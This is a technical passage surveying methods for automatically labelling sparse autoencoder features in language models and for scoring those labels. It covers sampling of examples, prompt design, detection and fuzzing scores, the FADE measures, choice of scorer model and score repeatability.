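Like the methods for image networks, OpenAI's procedure based its labels on a unit's strongest activations, which can hide that a neuron is polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues also used weaker activations when they scored a dictionary of 4,096 features. They excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active. For each of the rest, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and drew examples from every interval.

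Claude 2 acted as both explainer and scorer. To write a label, it saw 49 examples:

- ten from the top interval
- two from each of twelve lower intervals
- five chosen at random
- ten in which the most activating tokens appeared in other contexts

The last group helps show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain setting. One feature, for example, is active on "the" in texts about machine learning. Claude also received the tokens that the feature being labeled makes most and least likely to come next, and eight demonstrations by people on other features.

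In a new session, Claude received the label and 60 unseen examples of nine tokens each, and estimated all 540 activations at once. The score was Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the estimated and actual activations instead of their values. When Claude gave every token the same estimate, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of zero. Dictionary features scored significantly higher than neurons. In a further test, Claude judged from the label whether the feature promotes a given token as the next token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

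Human ratings gave a similar result. One member of the team rated the interpretability of 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for the neurons', so he could not even form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues then shuffled the subject model's weights, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. These features had a higher median simulation score than those from the real model. Many were active on only one token, so they were trivial to label and simulate. Among features not tied to a single token, those from the real model scored higher, and the test on next tokens gave only chance accuracy for the shuffled model. A high average simulation score therefore shows that a dictionary's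 features are easy to describe, but not that they reflect anything the model has learned.

The team also tried to correct for having chosen so many activating examples. They gave each token from a random example a weight of 1, and weighted the others by how often such activations occur in ordinary text. For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, an example from an interval containing a tenth of its activations gets a weight of 0.00001. Nearly all the weight then falls on text where the feature is inactive. Many features' scores dropped to almost zero, and a label could do well by leading Claude to predict zero nearly everywhere. Bricken and colleagues called this weighting the principled correction, but based their main results on the unweighted scores.

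OpenAI's original prompt is still used for sparse dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has a version called *oai_token-act-pair*, adapted to newer explainers such as GPT-4o. Simulation is now used less for scoring, partly because the scorer must estimate an activation for every token, and Paulo and colleagues developed five tests that need less computation.

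## Choosing the text examples and writing the prompt

An explainer can describe only the patterns that appear in its prompt, so the quality of a label depends heavily on how researchers collect and present the examples. Many of the published experiments on this come from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that reported its first results in July 2024, for dictionaries trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work there, then tested the same choices on Gemma 2 9B and released their pipeline as the Delphi library.

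### Collecting activations

Paulo and colleagues took their 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a web corpus, and cut them into about 39,000 contexts of 256 tokens. The subject model processes each context separately, so a feature cannot respond to text outside the current context. The table shows how many features have few or no examples with these settings and with others. A dash means that Paulo and colleagues don't give the figure.

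| Features in dictionary | Corpus | Tokens per context | Never active | Active about 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | – |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | – | about 10% |

The dictionary was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, and some of its features seem to become active only after that much text. The Pile is closer to the training data than RedPajama-v2 is. The smaller dictionary has fewer rarely active features, which suggested to Paulo and colleagues that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data.

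A feature that is active 200 times in 10 million tokens is active on one token in 50,000. That is just about enough for experiments like those of Paulo and colleagues, which use 40 activating passages to write a label and another 100 to test it. A feature active on one token in a million would provide only about ten examples in the same sample, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

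Smaller collections miss many more features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of several corpora. Of 300 candidate features in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, 258 activated at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. For the larger model Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating examples per feature cut the number of usable features by 51%.

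The corpus has less effect on the average quality of the labels. Paulo and colleagues computed a detection score, the share of passages that the scorer classified correctly, for features that were active often enough to label. The median score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile.

### What the explainer sees

For each feature, the explainer gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, only 1,280 of the 10 million tokens. The active tokens can be anywhere in an excerpt. Double angle brackets mark each run of active tokens, and a list after the excerpt gives their activations. The prompt also contains solved examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The instructions are to summarize the pattern briefly, pass over uninformative excerpts, and not mention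 the brackets or list several possible labels.

Some features are active on so many tokens that the brackets would surround most of the text. To avoid this, EleutherAI marks only tokens whose activation is above a chosen fraction of the excerpt's highest activation. In the solved example, the activations on "over", "the" and "moon" are 5, 6 and 9. A 30% threshold would mark all three words, and a 70% threshold would mark only "moon".

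Short excerpts can leave out the text that a feature responds to. For example, a feature might be active on ordinary words in a contract because the word "lease" appeared 150 tokens earlier. The 256-token context used to compute the activations includes "lease", but the 32-token excerpt given to the explainer does not. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to describe such features badly and left them for later work, because longer excerpts would require either fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer. Small changes in excerpt length made little difference to their scores, but a problem that affects only a few features would barely change an average over all of them.

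### Strong examples, weak examples or both

OpenAI's original procedure used the examples that activated a unit most strongly to write its label, while Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues compared these approaches on more than 500 features, writing labels from the strongest examples, from a random sample of all activating examples, or from equal numbers of examples in each activation band. They made the bands by ranking a feature's activating examples by strength and dividing them into equal groups.

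The test for each label used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the ranking, and 100 passages on which the feature was inactive. The table gives median scores. Detection tests the label on whole passages, and fuzzing tests it on marked tokens. The embedding score uses a small text-comparison model to measure whether activating passages are closer in meaning to the label than inactive ones are. Guessing would score about 0.5 on all three.

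| Source of examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Every activation band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Control: label of a random feature | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones. Their fuzzing and detection scores were lower partly because the test gives weak examples as much weight as strong ones. EleutherAI had seen the same pattern in 2024 and noted that scores should rise when the examples used for labeling resemble those used for testing. Researchers who test labels only on strong activations, as many earlier studies did, won't notice that the labels miss weak ones. The differences between methods are also small compared with those between features. With examples from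 every band, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.69 to 0.87.

Random sampling and sampling by band give similar results because they produce similar prompts. A random sample of 40 examples contains four from each tenth of the ranking on average, and has a 1.5% chance of missing the top tenth. With ten examples that chance rises to 35%, so sampling by band matters more when the prompt contains fewer examples.

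### The buffer and food features

A feature from a Gemma dictionary shows how using only the strongest examples can produce a worse label. Given those examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions, or colloquial words such as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93.

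A detection score of 0.74 means the scorer classified 148 of the 200 passages correctly. If it correctly rejected all 100 inactive passages, it recognized only 48 of the 100 activating ones. The first label sensibly describes the strongest examples, so a person who looked only at those would have no reason to doubt it. The second label is more accurate but awkward. Its words suggest that the feature may respond mainly to the letters "buff", which neither label mentions.

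The explainer made the opposite mistake with the second feature. Given the strongest examples, it described food and events involving food, often with mentions of leftovers, eating, serving or storing. This label scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That is true of almost any English text, and the label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than the label of an unrelated feature.

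The food label fit most of the test passages, which also came from the whole range of activations, so the pattern was present in the weaker examples and the explainer failed to find it. For other features, the weaker examples may really be noisy. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels from Delphi by hand and found that the strongest examples often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of activations, are much noisier. If only the top 2% of a feature's examples show a clear pattern, a random sample of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them.

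Mixing the strongest examples with examples from the whole range guards against both failures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the ranking, and takes the test passages from separate articles. Another option is to write one label from the strongest examples and one from the whole range, and keep whichever scores better. This would have chosen the better label for both features. But it makes the result depend more on the scorer, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found that choosing labels by score tended to exploit the scoring method instead of producing better descriptions.

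### Smaller effects of the prompt

The other choices that Paulo and colleagues tested made less difference. The first row below is their standard prompt, and each other row changes one thing.

| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 examples with activation values | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
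| No activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Chain of thought, in which the explainer works through the evidence in writing before it answers, took much longer and did not improve the labels. EleutherAI had found in 2024 that it led models to dwell on irrelevant details and write vague labels. Both groups used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

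Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, ran similar tests on a dictionary for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. One of their measures, clarity, tests whether the feature is more active on text a language model writes from the label than on ordinary text. Showing the explainer 50 activating examples instead of five raised average clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Solved examples helped a little more, raising clarity from 0.53 with none to 0.60 with five, and using 20 added another 0.01. Giving activations as numbers scored slightly better than only marking the active tokens (0.59 against 0.57).

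Prompt format mattered more for older explainers. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's format, which puts an activation next to every token, with four simpler formats on neurons in GPT-2 XL. Five of the researchers also rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Format | Tokens in prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Simulation score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
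|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation beside every token | 2,338 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Brackets around the most active tokens | 886 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list with activations | 1,360 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as explainer, all four simpler formats beat the original. With GPT-4, the differences mostly disappeared, and the remaining reason to prefer a simpler format was that it was shorter. Paulo and colleagues' prompt resembles the last format in the table.

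None of these formats includes similar text where the feature is inactive, so the prompt would contain no evidence that "the word stop" is too broad a label for a feature active only on "don't stop". Bricken and colleagues' prompt did include such text, and Delphi now has an option that finds inactive passages similar in meaning to the activating ones and adds them to the prompt. A sample configuration in Delphi's documentation uses up to 15 activating passages and five inactive ones. The documentation gives no scores for this option.

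### Defaults and signs of failure

These experiments suggest a reasonable starting point for choosing examples and writing the prompt, but some labels will still fall short. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which better sampling might fix. Two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long. The other seven were for features better described by their effect on the model's output, which can't be seen from activating examples alone.

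When a label fails, the examples help to show why. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes labels that miss a shared pattern in spelling or word parts, labels that miss a shared topic or tone, and features whose examples have no coherent pattern. New examples or a better prompt may help with the first two problems, but the third is a problem with the dictionary.

| Choice | Reasonable default | Sign of failure |
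|---|---|---|
| Text | At least 10 million tokens similar to the dictionary's training data, in contexts of the training length if affordable | Many features have too few examples, or become active only on another corpus |
| Excerpt length | 32 tokens | The marked words look unrelated until more of the passage is visible |
| Sampling | About 40 examples, some of the strongest and the rest from every band | The scorer misses weak examples (too narrow), or the label names only parts of speech and scores near 0.5 (too vague) |
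| Marking | Delimiters with activation values | Most of each excerpt is marked |
| Instructions | About five solved examples, no chain of thought | The label is a long list of tokens |
| Inactive examples | A few similar passages | New text written to fit the label doesn't activate the feature |

Puri and colleagues give an example of the last sign. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt", and text written from that label activated it poorly.

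Repeating a run with a new random draw of examples is also worthwhile. When van der Ben and colleagues did this, average scores stayed fairly stable but the scores of individual features did not. For detection, differences between features that persisted across draws accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M and 7% on Apertus-8B, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 50% as unreliable. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. The study's text samples were about 3% as large as Paulo and colleagues', which may have made the draws less stable. The labels stayed similar even when their scores changed, so comparing their wording would not have revealed the problem.

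## Scoring a label and knowing how far to trust the score

A score replaces a person's judgment of a label, so users need to know which errors would lower the score and whether a second run would give the same result. In simulation, the scorer estimates an activation for every token, while in most newer tests it only decides whether a passage, or a marked word in it, fits the label.

### A label as a classifier

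Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that sorts passages by whether they should activate the feature. They ignore exactly how strongly a feature activates because SAE features are so rarely active that most of the variation is between zero and nonzero values. A rule that predicts the feature's average activation wherever the label fits, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of that variation.

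For example, suppose a feature is active on "stop" when the word follows "don't", "never" or "can't". Of a million passages, 100 activate the feature, and 60 of those contain "don't stop". Another 1,000 contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop". The table shows how two imperfect labels would score.

| Label | Fits, feature active (hits) | Fits, feature inactive (false alarms) | Doesn't fit, feature active (misses) | Doesn't fit, feature inactive | Precision | Recall |
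|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 998,900 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| "the phrase don't stop" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 999,900 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that also activate the feature. The label "the word stop" is too broad, so its precision is low: only 100 of the 1,100 passages that fit it activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label, and it is low for "the phrase don't stop" because that label is too narrow.

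Accuracy over all million passages would be useless, because a label that fitted nothing would be right 99.99% of the time. Researchers therefore test labels on a balanced sample, such as 100 activating and 100 inactive passages. If the inactive passages are random, "the word stop" gets a nearly perfect score, since only one inactive passage in a thousand contains the word. It scores higher than "the phrase don't stop", which gets 0.80, even though ten out of eleven passages containing "stop" in ordinary text don't activate the feature.

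The choice of inactive passages can reverse this result. If half of them contain "stop" in other contexts, the broad label drops to 0.75 and the narrow one stays at 0.80. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context, because such passages seldom contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking inactive passages from features with similar directions in the dictionary, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels failed to distinguish such features.

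### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and outputs 1 or 0 for each. It does not have to identify where in a passage the feature is active, so a label that describes the right kind of text can score well even if it gets the specific words wrong.

The label also doesn't specify how literally the scorer should apply it. One solved example in the prompt uses the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The answer provided marks a passage about tackles and guards as a match, but not one about a defensive end.

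Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. The marks are on the tokens that activate the feature in some passages and on the wrong tokens in others. This is close to what simulation tests, because predicting a sparse feature mostly means finding the few tokens where it is not zero.

The two tests can give very different scores for the same label. One feature in the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary has a label describing verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is active on "is" in sentences like "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". When the scorer saw "is" marked, it correctly judged that the word fitted the label. Without marks, it had little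 basis for judging, because nearly every English sentence contains such a verb and the label leaves out the contexts in which the feature activates. It rejected passages that activated the feature and accepted others that did not, including one about a neuroscientist praising some research.

Fuzzing can also score a label too highly when the wrong marks are easy to spot. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell whether the marked text was part of a link, while simulation required predicting which part of the link would activate the feature.

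### Embedding and surprisal

Two tests that use less compute give each passage a number for how well it matches the label, without asking the scorer a question. They then check whether activating passages get higher numbers than inactive ones. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random activating passage has a higher number than a random inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

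Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Each passage is rated by the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and got similar scores from one with 7 billion.

Embedding scoring works best for labels about a topic. One feature was active on the word "plus", and its label described logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about baking potato bread for Anzac Day does not resemble a description of conjunctions, even if it begins with "Plus". Another feature's label described words for direction, movement or progression. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, and the label scored 0.74 on embedding, but it scored 0.04 on simulation because the scorer picked the wrong words.

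Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict. For a passage x and a label z, the number is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". If the label is "text related to banking", a passage about bank branches should become much more probable, and one about kitchens should not. The comparison with z₀ matters because some passages are easy to predict under any label. Paulo and colleagues think their version could be improved, since it agrees least with the other scores.

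### Anthropic's specificity rubric

These tests all score the fit between a label and a text as a yes, a no or a similarity. Templeton and colleagues wanted a finer judgment for abstract features, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate activating text from 0 to 3. A 0 means the concept is irrelevant throughout the passage, compared with ordinary internet text. A 1 means it is only vaguely related or not near the active token. A 2 means it is loosely related to the active token or present nearby. A 3 means the feature cleanly identifies the text.

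"Scaling Monosemanticity" collected about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. Claude judged the strongest activations highly consistent with the labels, but ratings fell as activations weakened. For example, the strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Randomly chosen SAE features also got higher ratings than randomly chosen neurons.

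Templeton and colleagues call this property specificity. It corresponds to recall in the table above, because both measure how much of the activating text fits the label. The rubric would give "the word stop" full marks, since every activating passage contains the word. Catching that error would require measuring how reliably the feature is active on text that fits the label, which they call sensitivity. They found this hard to do rigorously because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation.

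### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

The clarity measure in FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, tests this missing property by comparing text written from the label with ordinary text:

clarity = |2P − 1|

Here P is the share of pairs, each with one written passage and one ordinary passage, in which the written one has the higher activation. Ties must count as half, or a feature inactive on every passage would get a perfect score. P is then an AUC, so a clarity of 0.60 corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. Clarity uses the absolute value because some neurons represent a concept by becoming less active.

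Suppose a model writes ten passages for "the word stop", only one contains "don't stop", and the feature is inactive on all the ordinary passages. Then P is (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55, and clarity is 0.10. For "the phrase don't stop", all ten passages activate the feature, so clarity is 1. Clarity therefore exposes the error that detection missed, but it doesn't show that "the phrase don't stop" is too narrow.

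Responsiveness and purity use real text. A scorer reads passages taken from the feature's strongest activations and from lower levels, and rates each 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. Puri and colleagues discard the passages rated 1. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, with P now comparing passages rated 2 with those rated 0. Purity is the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

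Purity is computed by going down the list of passages from most to least active. At each step j, pⱼ is the share of passages so far that fit the label, and rⱼ is the share of all fitting passages that have been found so far. "Precision" in this formula is the feature's precision as a classifier for the concept, whereas the table above treats the label as the classifier and the feature as its target. Low purity is therefore mainly a sign that the feature activates on text the label doesn't cover.

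Suppose only five of 100 passages activate the "stop" feature, and its label is "the phrase don't stop". The passages ranked first, third and fourth by activation fit the label, while those ranked second and fifth contain "never stop". The other 95 contain neither phrase. Purity is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81. Responsiveness is 0.99, because the three fitting passages rank above nearly all of the other 97. Adding more irrelevant passages would push responsiveness closer to 1 but leave purity unchanged.

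Puri and colleagues used the measures to diagnose problems with individual labels. One feature responded strongly to "each", as its label indicated, but also to many unrelated words, and had low clarity and purity. Another feature was polysemantic, and its purity was low because the label covered only the main concept. A label that was much too broad lowered responsiveness and purity.

They also found that labels with good simulation scores can still have such problems. They examined labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from an explainer that another team had trained to write labels with high simulation scores. The top tenth of labels by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

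The table shows how each test would treat three common errors if the inactive passages were random.

| Test | Label too broad | Label too narrow | Right kind of text, wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Usually missed | Caught | Missed |
| Fuzzing | Usually missed | Caught | Caught |
| Embedding and surprisal | Usually missed | Partly caught | Mostly missed |
| Specificity rubric | Missed | Caught | Caught |
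| Clarity | Caught | Missed | Mostly missed |
| Responsiveness | Usually missed | Often missed | Missed |
| Purity | Usually missed | Caught | Missed |

Detection and purity reveal narrow labels only if the test includes weak activations as well as strong ones. The table also holds only if the scorer applies the label correctly.

### Baselines and human ratings

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret unless you know what a bad label would score. In Paulo and colleagues' control, labels of random features had a median score of 0.51, but a quarter of them scored at least 0.57 on fuzzing. The team also labeled the features of an untrained SAE with random weights. The median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, and a quarter of the features scored at least 0.60 on fuzzing. A score below about 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

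Trained dictionaries did much better, with median fuzzing scores ranging from 0.73 for a small Gemma dictionary to 0.81 for a large Llama one. Gemma's neurons reached 0.62 when only the 32 most active on each token counted as active. Llama's neurons reached 0.55, no better than the untrained dictionary.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. Raters saw a label and a passage and chose one of four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The study covered 700 passages and 81 labels, with at least five passages for each feature. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the labels matched the human ranking. It also shows how the scores correlated with one another on a separate set of 800 labels.

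| Spearman correlation with | Fuzzing | Simulation | Detection | Surprisal | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | – | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Detection | 0.73 | 0.44 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Fuzzing agreed best with people, although its lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. With 81 labels, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection. Surprisal and embedding agreed with people much less. Paulo and colleagues suggest using methods that take little compute, like embedding, to separate clearly bad labels from good ones, and using more than one test when possible.

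The human raters judged whether a label described the tokens on which a feature was active. This task is much like fuzzing, which may partly explain why fuzzing ranked first. The raters were not asked to find text that fits the label but leaves the feature inactive, so a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings is weak evidence that fuzzing can detect labels that are too broad.

### How the scorer changes the score

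A low score can also mean that the scorer misread a good label. Paulo and colleagues had three models score labels and got the following median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The smallest model gave lower scores on every test. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the scorer left fuzzing scores unchanged, slightly lowered detection scores, and raised simulation scores. Simulation requires estimating activations, which is harder than answering yes or no, so a stronger scorer has more room to help. Switching from Llama 70B to Llama 8B lowered the fuzzing score by 0.06, a larger effect than that of most of the prompt changes Paulo and colleagues tested, so scores from different scorers are not directly comparable.

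Puri and colleagues measured how often smaller models gave the same rating as GPT-4o on about 288,000 passages. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 243,233 of these, partly present in 24,766 and clearly present in 19,716. The first row of the table, added here for comparison, shows a hypothetical scorer that always answers "absent".

| Scorer | Overall agreement | When clearly present | When partly present | When absent |
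|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 84.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.6% | 79.3% | 44.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compressed | 88.3% | 92.6% | 31.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 85.6% | 14.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.2% | 70.3% | 9.9% | 77.4% |

Overall agreement is misleading here, because the scorer that never reads the passages beats Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama-3.1-8B finds most of the passages that clearly express the concept. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini have almost the same overall agreement, but GPT-4o mini misses more clear cases, and Llama-3.3-70B more often finds the concept where GPT-4o does not. All the models did poorly on partial matches, which is a reason for FADE to discard them. Puri and colleagues concluded that models smaller than Llama-3.1-8B are probably not good enough to act as scorers. The table does not show how often GPT-4o was right,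 because it was the standard of comparison.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, propose a new way to train SAEs and use GPT-5-mini to score the labels. To check the scorer, they gave three people the same job on 30 features. Each person looked at a feature's activating examples, wrote a label, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. The correlation between each person's feature scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

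The correlation is the more informative figure, because many of the 450 decisions were easy. In the published example, the label is about round shapes and most of the passages are unrelated. People and GPT-5-mini each used their own labels, so the study tested the whole procedure, not just whether GPT-5-mini's decisions match a person's when both use the same label.

Jin and colleagues then repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5. The average score for each of five kinds of dictionary changed by less than 0.01, and their ranking stayed the same. Within each kind, the two models' scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94. For this kind of yes-or-no test, a small recent model seems to be about as good a scorer as a large one.

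### Whether a score repeats

Even with a fixed scorer, a label's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed four things one at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of examples, with five draws of ten sequences from each feature's 100 most activating
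- the explainer, which was either of two small commercial models
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The main measure of repeatability was the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features measures the differences among them that persist across conditions. Variance within features measures how much a single feature's score changes when the conditions change. Suppose that features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that repeated scores for a single feature have a standard deviation of 0.1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the features are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same noise gives an ICC of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. A low ICC can therefore come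 from noisy scores, from features that barely differ, or from both. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the features' scores differ less than expected from noise alone.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
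| Draw of examples | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call ICC values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and higher ones good. Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scorer responds to the label's meaning. But Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, and it may be unusually good at interpreting its own wording. Every ICC in the table was below 0.5 when the corpus or the sampled examples changed.

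Some variation between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for program code may have nothing to respond to on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the variation between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. When features were scored by simulation, the ten best on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

The draws show most clearly that the test passages themselves add noise. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

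The top ten features from different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance on simulation and purity, as on detection. For the 239 Pythia features, chance alone would give an average of 0.4 shared features. But when only the wording changed on Apertus-8B, about nine of the ten features stayed the same on simulation and detection. Someone who picks the ten highest-scoring features from one draw, perhaps to study or steer a model, is therefore choosing partly by chance.

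The study's scores probably look less repeatable than they would in a larger test. Detection used only ten activating and ten inactive passages, so one answer changes a score by 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across the Pythia features was 0.05 to 0.06, so the differences between features were about as large as the effect of one answer. In Paulo and colleagues' tests with 200 passages, one answer changes the score by only 0.005.

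The published simulation prompt calls for one number per text, while OpenAI's procedure compares activations token by token. The average simulation score for all Pythia features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. Such a shift counts as disagreement in an ICC for random draws, even if it affects every feature equally. But it cannot explain the change in the top ten, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

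### Pipeline choices and dictionary designs

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs: a standard SAE, one that nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, and one that keeps only the most active features across a batch of text. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from each choice in the pipeline.

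On Pythia-160M, the design accounted for no more than 2% of the variation on any metric. On Apertus-8B, it accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores and no more than 3% on the other metrics. The corpus accounted for 60% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. The draw of examples accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores on both models, and more than 60% for purity. The percentages in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in its full table, but in both, the pipeline choices together account for more of the variation than the design.

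These percentages are approximate because the experiments covered only some combinations of the choices. They also depend on which choices the team varied. For instance, including computer code as a corpus makes the corpus matter more. A direct comparison of average scores supports the same conclusion. The largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations. It occurred on simulation, and the same two designs were practically tied on fuzzing.

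A study can still compare two dictionaries if it puts both through the same pipeline and scores hundreds of features, because much of the noise in individual scores averages out. Comparing averages from different papers is much riskier, because a difference in corpus or sampling could be larger than any difference between the dictionaries. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

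### Reliability and validity

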